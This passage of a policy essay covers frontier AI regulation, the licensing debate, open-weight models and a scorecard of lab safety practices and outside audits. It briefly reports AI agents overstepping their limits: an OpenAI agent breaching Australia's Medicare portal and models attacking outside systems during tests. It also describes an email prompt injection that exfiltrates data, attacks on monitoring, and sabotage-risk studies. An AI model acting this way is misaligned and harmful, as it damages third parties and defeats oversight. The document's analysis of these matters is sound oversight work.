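The evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues wanted would not protect anyone if developers could ignore bad results. Two months later, in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered how governments could address this problem. Licensing was only one of the options they discussed, but it dominated the debate that followed. The idea was already controversial because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in May for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts.

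### Which models the rules would cover

The rules would apply to frontier AI models, which "Frontier AI Regulation" defined by the dangerous capabilities they could have. For example, a model might produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, evade human control by deceiving people, or let a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely.

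The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Someone who trains a model only to find toxic molecules intends the harm or can at least foresee it, and the authors thought more targeted laws could deal with such cases.

The word "could" matters because some of the proposed duties begin before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so regulators need an indicator they can check in advance. The authors suggested starting with models that take more computing power to train than any before them, perhaps 10²⁶ operations, although better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. Some of them preferred a different definition, covering any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, because a regulator could then apply the rules without first estimating how dangerous a model might be.

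### Three problems

Many proposals at the time would have regulated AI in particular settings, such as law enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that developers may not know what their models can do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. New abilities can also emerge after release, as they did with GPT-3. The problem exists whenever tests before release miss important abilities, even if sudden jumps are rare.

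The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users find prompts that get around its restrictions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the owner's data to the attacker. A model that writes persuasive text can be used for a company's staff newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and the developer cannot foresee during training how it will be used.

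The proliferation problem is that a dangerous model may spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build it. Developers publish some models, thieves may steal others, and competitors often reproduce a new result within one or two years. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several websites.

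These problems make one another worse. A developer might publish a model without knowing that it can help with cyberattacks, and by the time anybody finds out, criminals and hostile governments could have copies. The authors concluded that regulation has to cover development and release as well as use.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

The first of the proposal's three building blocks is a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. Companies would try out practices, the useful ones would become voluntary standards, and some of those might later become law.

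Regulators would also need to see what developers are doing. They could audit companies, protect employees who report dangers, and invite or require companies to disclose information. Some of this information would be valuable to a thief or a foreign government, so the authors advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to let few people see it.

The remaining building block is compliance. Companies could certify themselves, or a supervisory authority could publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them or, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. A government could also require licences.

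Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the first standards require developers to assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would have enough access, time and money to check the assessment properly. The developer would then follow a fixed scheme to decide how to release the model.

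| Result of the assessment | What the developer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor use closely, perhaps for 12 months | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
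| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Check customers' identities, limit further training, prohibit some applications | An assistant that helps to develop vaccines but could also help someone evade them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce enough | Do not release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and arrange its manufacture |

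After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and would keep the ability to withdraw the model. The need to be able to withdraw a model is a strong reason not to publish a risky model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The authors expected stricter standards for frontier models to follow, such as a rule against large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

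### How far the paper goes on licensing

"Frontier AI Regulation" states firmly that self-regulation is unlikely to be sufficient and that governments will need to intervene. It is more hesitant about licensing, which it says "is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It adds that requiring licences for the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified.

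A government could license only the wide deployment of a model, much as it approves drugs, or it could license development too. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives reasons for the stricter option of licensing development. A model can be stolen before its release, and companies use models internally or try them on small groups first. A development licence could require good security and a risk assessment before training. There are precedents in the United States, which requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens register with the government.

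"Frontier AI Regulation" also warned against rushing, because standards were immature and a regulator with too little expertise might come to depend on the companies it regulates. The paper therefore argues only that governments may need licensing if models become dangerous enough and weaker measures fail. It does not include a test for when these conditions are met, so people who agreed with the whole paper could still disagree about whether the next model should require a license.

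### Was it too weak?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had warmly praised the evaluation paper, was disappointed by this one and called its support for licensing half-hearted. "Frontier AI Regulation" did not propose government oversight of training runs or computing power, or discuss when a developer should stop training. Stein-Perlman objected especially to its reliance on penalties after the fact. One footnote gives an example of an egregious case, in which a company repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from a regulator. A regulator cannot wait for repeated violations if a single one could kill everyone.

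Justin Bullock, a coauthor, replied that no regulator can guarantee perfect compliance and that the aim was to have a system in place before models became that dangerous. Bullock also pointed out that a development licence would involve some oversight of training.

Anderljung conceded more, accepting that the world needed stronger versions of what the paper proposed. In Anderljung's view, governments would need something like licences to deploy models, and ideally to train particularly risky ones, and cloud companies might have to check whether their largest customers had a licence. But Anderljung thought the paper's main value was that people from many organisations had jointly made the case for regulation, and that this justified the weaker recommendations that often result from having many coauthors on a contentious topic. Anderljung also thought that loud calls for strict rules from industry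 could backfire, because people might suspect the companies' motives.

This was a reasonable trade-off, but it means the paper doesn't reliably show what its leaders wanted. In January 2024 its two corresponding authors, Anderljung and Korinek, went further in an article for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They expected a new federal body would probably have to lead the government's work on frontier AI. They suggested companies might have to make a safety case to the regulator for the riskiest systems, putting the burden of proof on the developer. They also listed licensing among the powers the government might need.

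Stein-Perlman's criticism depends on how severe the risks are. Fines may deter a company from careless releases that help fraudsters, but they are useless after an irreversible catastrophe. Of the binding enforcement tools in the 2023 paper, licensing is the main one that works in advance, and the one the authors were most cautious about.

### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard thought the proposals were dangerous for the opposite reason. His critique began as a red-team review of the paper. Jade Leung and Anderljung gave him pre-release versions, and another coauthor, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the argument. The published paper includes thanks to Howard for his feedback.

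Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer can promise safety only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a restricted service, but people inside the company still have the much more capable full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this gives them a huge advantage over everybody else, including the government that regulates them. Rivals and criminals then have a strong incentive to steal the model or train their own. Licensing adds to the danger because newcomers need permission to catch up, and because whoever controls the licensing board controls access to the technology.

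Howard thought that if AI does not become so powerful, licensing would be unnecessary and might let companies capture a valuable market, but that society could tolerate this. The main objection therefore shares much the same premise as the paper, that AI may become powerful enough to threaten society. Howard wanted governments to regulate use instead, such as by holding people liable for harm, requiring disclosure before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing equipment such as DNA printers. Supporting open models would let many more people look for threats and build defences.

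The paper had already addressed part of this objection. It listed centralisation of power, regulatory capture and abuse by governments among the risks of its own proposal, and suggested support for smaller developers and action against companies that abuse their market position. Anderljung and Korinek added that the rules would probably apply only to a handful of companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. These are good replies to a worry about competition, but Howard's deeper worry is that any developer has far better access to its model than the public does. Licensing five companies instead of one would help, but the public would still have only the restricted service.

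Howard was less convincing in arguing that developing a model cannot be harmful because models cause no harm until someone uses them. Companies use models internally before they sell them, and in 2026 several models attacked outside organisations' systems during tests. If testing counts as a kind of use, as Howard could reply, then rules about use would have to cover what happens inside the developer, which is much of what the paper proposed.

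The danger of abuse also depends on who controls the licences. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that this was no longer hypothetical in the United States. It said the administration had begun to decide when companies could release their strongest models, without authority from Congress and under a secret framework. The think tank, a critic of the administration, warned that a president could use this power to favour one company or give early access only to political allies. The report's author, Adam Conner, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that even in October outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. Such secrecy removes most of the checks described as necessary in the 2023 paper.

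### Is a model like a drug?

Other critics doubted that licensing would work even if it were run honestly. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had asked Congress for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined what makes such a system work. The regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, companies have a reason to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would.

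Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that help the FDA:

- A drug is an identifiable molecule. Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product.
- Doctors know many of the ways in which drugs cause harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. Nobody can list all the harms that AI might cause, let alone their probabilities.
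- Hospitals, funders and statisticians take part in drug trials, so regulators know about them. A lab can test a model in private.

Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

Carpenter and Ezell stressed that better tests and institutions could make approval workable for AI. One difference they found between drugs and AI even supports licensing at the development stage. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal and use an unreleased model.

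Testing has improved most in cybersecurity. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that mandatory review is feasible there because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. A successful attack shows that the model can exploit the flaw, but a failed one might only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or that it held back. These tests are therefore better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one.

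*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommended incident reports and third-party audits with government oversight. These would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a large new bureaucracy. The brief warned that a single AI regulator could conflict with agencies that already oversee particular uses of AI.

### Rules for developers instead of models

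*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than individual models. A government could take this approach if nobody can say where one model ends and another begins. Dean Ball later joined the White House science office.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised the use of training compute to decide which models the rules cover. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to reason about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers would also find it hard to decide what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

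A rule that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities is closer to the 2023 definition, but it gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the rule.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested regulating any developer that spends more than a certain amount on advanced AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The rules could then apply to everything the company does, including how it guards secret algorithms and whether it screens for employees who might sabotage its systems. They compared AI companies with banks, whose failures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

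This is a better answer to the problem of definition than anything in the 2023 paper, and it spares small companies. But it doesn't settle the argument about licensing, because Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on what the rules should require. The options they described ranged from simple disclosure to the kind of oversight nuclear plants face, including operating licences. They expected that courts and regulators could deal with companies that split up to stay below the limit, but they had no good answer if models well behind the frontier are also dangerous.

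### Open models a few months behind

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had raised a similar problem in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, and that governments would need ever more surveillance to catch them as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would buy a few years at most. Their argument about enforcement holds whether or not the risks are as severe as the frontier AI regulation paper suggested.

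By 2026 open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general capability index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a somewhat longer lag in cybersecurity. Falling costs only partly explain the short lag, since companies as rich as Amazon now publish weights too.

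Howard's worst case, in which only a few companies have powerful models, is therefore less likely than it seemed in 2023, but it is still possible because these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for themselves. The case for licensing has also weakened, because an American agency that refuses a licence cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model a few months later. Rules based on a company's spending have the same limit, and so would the oversight of training runs that Stein-Perlman wanted, unless other countries adopted it.

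Governments could try to restrict open models directly. In the United States, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concluded that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not rule out licensing in general. But *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argued that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI framework does not cover them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

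A licence could still give people time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues compared restraint in publishing frontier models with the embargo on newly found software flaws, much as Howard had done for GPT-2. Six months may be enough to fix a good deal of software, if people install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Six months is probably too short to prepare for a new biological weapon. Anderljung and Korinek accepted that regulators might have to concentrate on how people use AI if smaller, open models came to dominate. Even before then, a delay is useful only if somebody uses it to build defences, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, which Anderljung and colleagues welcomed but left for others to work out.

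## Did the labs do what their own staff had recommended?

The labs could have adopted most of the papers' recommendations without waiting for a law, but they never promised to. Their employees signed as individuals, and both the 2020 report and the regulation paper state that a coauthor might not endorse everything in them. Anthropic did not exist in April 2020, although Jack Clark, who signed that month's report while at OpenAI, later cofounded the company. A scorecard can therefore show whether the companies followed their own experts' advice, but a low score doesn't mean they broke a promise.

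### The scorecard

The table covers the 2020 report's recommendations for developers, including outside audits, and those added in the 2023 papers. The 2023 additions were that developers should assess a model's risks before deploying it, let outsiders scrutinise the assessment, and follow rules for how the result affects the decision to deploy.

An entry counts as "done" if the lab took the step and outsiders can see that it did. It counts as "partly" if the lab acted late, covered only some models or incidents, or left out an important part of the recommendation. "Not done" means the lab has withheld what the paper called for, and a dash means there is too little evidence to decide. The cut-off date is 5 December 2026.

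| Recommendation | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run red-teaming exercises and share methods (2020) | Done: retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might and published the results, 2025 | Done: published a way to make one language model attack another, 2022 | Done: let a METR employee attack its internal monitoring, 2026 |
| Try bias and safety bounties (2020) | Done: offered $25,000 for a way around its biology safeguards, 2025 | Partly: paid for security flaws in AI products, 2023 | Done: offered up to $15,000 for ways around its safeguards, 2024 |
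| Share information about incidents (2020) | Partly: published 19 cases by October 2026, but Australia learned of one about three months late | – | Partly: published its own accounts of several cases, 2026 |
| Develop and share privacy tools (2020) | – | Done: released TensorFlow Privacy, 2019 | Partly: tested secure enclaves with AISI on small models, by January 2026 |
| Measure one project's compute in detail (2020) | Not done: withheld GPT-4's hardware and training method, 2023 | – | Not done: called compute information commercially sensitive, 2026 |
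| Allow audits and outside scrutiny (2020, 2023) | Partly: agreed to four assessments with limited access, November 2026 | Partly: gave METR access to internal models for a pilot, early 2026 | Partly: gave METR employee-like access but kept redaction rights, October 2026 |
| Assess risks before deployment (2023) | Partly: tested gpt-oss but released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, 2025 | Partly: published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report three weeks after release, 2025 | Partly: publishes risk reports, but METR found the evidence in one inadequate, 2026 |
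| Link risk to deployment through set rules (2023) | Partly: safety framework since December 2023 | Partly: safety framework since May 2024 | Partly: safety framework since September 2023 |

More than half of the entries are marked "partly". The labs did best on red teaming and bounties, which are fairly cheap and let the company decide what becomes public. They did worst on disclosing compute figures, which could help a rival.

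Some of the good marks were easy to earn. The 2020 report recommended only that developers try bounties, so a single programme is enough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes rewarded people for getting past safeguards but not for finding bias, although finding bias was half of the original idea. Google released TensorFlow Privacy, a set of tools for training models with differential privacy, a year before the report came out. Five people at Google signed the report, so on privacy they may have been recommending what their employer already did.

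Red teaming has gone further than the report asked. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's models, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues counted among the promising developments of 2025.

### Incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. No developer was publishing nearly as many in 2020. But most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later.

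In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The 2020 report's proposal for incident sharing would not have prevented this, because it was meant mainly to let developers learn from one another without being named. An anonymous database would be useful to other labs, but Australia needed prompt notice that an agent had got into its systems.

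Anthropic has published detailed accounts of cases in which its models attacked outside systems during tests. Both companies score "partly" because each wrote its own account. Readers cannot tell which incidents are missing.

### Compute figures

OpenAI helped lead the report that asked for detailed compute figures, but three years later it withheld such details about GPT-4. Anthropic still takes a similar view. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company cannot publish.

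The 2020 report itself acknowledged that such figures could intensify a race, which is a reasonable argument for keeping them secret. An auditor can avoid this problem by examining the figures in private and publishing a conclusion. METR did this in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute and concluded that faster growth in compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration. Because the data is not public, nobody else can repeat the analysis.

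OpenAI became a little more open about its progress in November, when it released data on its models' perplexity over time (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The data may therefore help outsiders track how fast the models are improving, but they don't replace an account of the computing behind the models.

### Safety frameworks

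The labs responded to the 2023 papers mainly by publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these frameworks, the labs adopted a July 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues that developers should decide in advance which test results would lead to which restrictions.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to find out what companies had committed to. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a good framework first states how much risk the company will accept, then sets pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a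 matching level of effectiveness, and if they can't, the company stops developing or deploying the model.

Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Because a young industry might be expected to look bad beside nuclear power, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

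The frameworks are weakest on the points that would bind a company. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall at all the companies together. Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

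This is why all three labs score only "partly" on rules. Some findings would rule out release under the fixed scheme that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, but a company with a discretionary framework can reach the same findings and still release the model. Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so a company may behave better in practice than its framework requires without this affecting its score.

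The labs have not always published their safety reports on time either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report on it three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Customers were using both models before outsiders could read about the test results, though neither case proves that the company skipped its tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that published reports often omitted the methods of outside evaluators, and sometimes even the evaluators' names.

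### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside scrutiny has changed more than any other practice in the scorecard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers at the end of 2025. Those with more access usually had it under confidential contracts and depended on the company's goodwill to be invited back.

One exception was METR's review of Anthropic's summer 2025 report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model would work against the company from inside. METR saw existing internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues considered this one of the first audits to reach level 1 on their four-level scale.

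Later reviews were more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

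METR's next assessment was much larger. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

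METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

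Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR also saw, put the central estimate just below two but added that a higher figure was plausible. This difference bears on whether Anthropic had been candid. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

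The public claim was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading. Brundage and colleagues had wanted claims precise enough to be proved false, and this one met that standard, but it took an auditor with access to the private report to see the problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

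Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

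### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the terms for two of them, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

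| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned |
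| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; no payment; nothing published about models used only inside OpenAI |

The subjects are well chosen. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test models during training as well as before release, and three of these projects deal directly with training or internal use.

However, the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its arrangement was not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request to see more. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's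 staff are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

That rule could defeat much of the purpose of working inside the company. An employee worried about a safety problem may not want a manager to know about the conversation, and may have noticed something the assessors would never think to ask about. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

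OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had created it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge.

Google DeepMind has taken part in less of this. The clearest case of its participation is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside a company might act against it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

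### Who can check the auditor?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the right to remove information from the assessors' reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

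A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text. On 4 December, White (2026), who runs the company's UK and Irish business, refused but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a commercial reason for not publishing a document doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can keep it confidential.

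Byrne has the better argument. If disclosure would speed up rivals, Anthropic has grounds not to publish the evidence, but letting a few legislators read it in confidence would be much less risky. They could also bring in experts to check whether the evidence METR saw supports its conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already provides for a second reader of this kind, because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, although that committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

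For now, the public has to trust METR, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the public shouldn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that METR is small and has only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

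METR's record partly answers this objection, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and wording and took no payment for the largest study. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access and METR could do little except tell people, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

Commercial evaluators may have stronger conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to test models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. The first recommendation of the 2020 report was to set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits, so the industry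 has made little progress since then, at least on funding.

### AVERI takes up the task

The organisation that most resembles that task force came from outside the labs. Miles Brundage, a lead author of the 2020 report, left OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. The institute launched publicly in January 2026. It tries to work out how to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal", as Brundage put it in *The Launch of AVERI*, but does not aim to be the main auditor. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

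AVERI launched with the paper on auditing by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. The paper is considerably more demanding than the 2020 report, which discussed audits of AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wanted auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. They also wanted an audit's conclusions to expire once the facts behind them change, because a developer may update a model within days.

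The paper also proposes stricter rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a lab. A supervisory body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is modeled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, which Congress created after accounting scandals such as Enron. Brundage and colleagues wanted most auditors to be private because governments have trouble hiring enough experts and because this would avoid giving one institution too much power.

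The arrangements of late 2026 meet some of these standards. METR's access to Anthropic's staff, tools and internal data probably goes beyond level 1, and OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. But no supervisory body exists, and each company still negotiates its own terms with each assessor, so the results are hard to compare. For example, a clean report from Transluce after six weeks at OpenAI would mean something different from one by METR after months at Anthropic.

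### Promises to the White House

The labs also made promises that overlap with the papers' recommendations. In July 2023, seven companies, including all three labs in the scorecard, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included red teaming, bounties, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on models. Nine more companies signed later.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside red team or limited which employees could access its model weights. A company got a point only if its own public documents from before 2025 showed that it had met the indicator.

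OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Anthropic and Google each scored at least 60 percent. The average was 53 percent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them.

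These scores look much better than those for safety frameworks, mainly because the two studies set different tests. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for evidence that a company had acted on a vaguely worded promise. Stelling and colleagues asked whether a company had committed itself to risk management comparable to a nuclear operator's. A lab can do well on the first test by publishing a lot, even if its framework leaves every hard decision open.

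The method used by Wang and colleagues can also underrate a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it because describing its defences could help a thief. They considered this and still thought that companies could reveal more without harming their security. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, which is close to what the 2020 report had recommended for developers' claims.

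### Did the papers make the difference?

A "done" in the scorecard doesn't show that a lab acted because of a paper. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House commitments, because public evidence rarely shows what a company would have done without them. Red teaming and bounties came from computer security, where companies had used them for years, so a lab that hired security staff would probably have adopted both without the papers.

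Safety frameworks are more closely connected to the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs within six months of the regulation paper, before any government had secured a promise to write one. Some of the people who worked on the 2023 papers were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But most of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study published frameworks only around or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments secured commitments to produce them. Political pressure is the simpler explanation for these companies, and European and Californian law has since given them further reasons to have frameworks.

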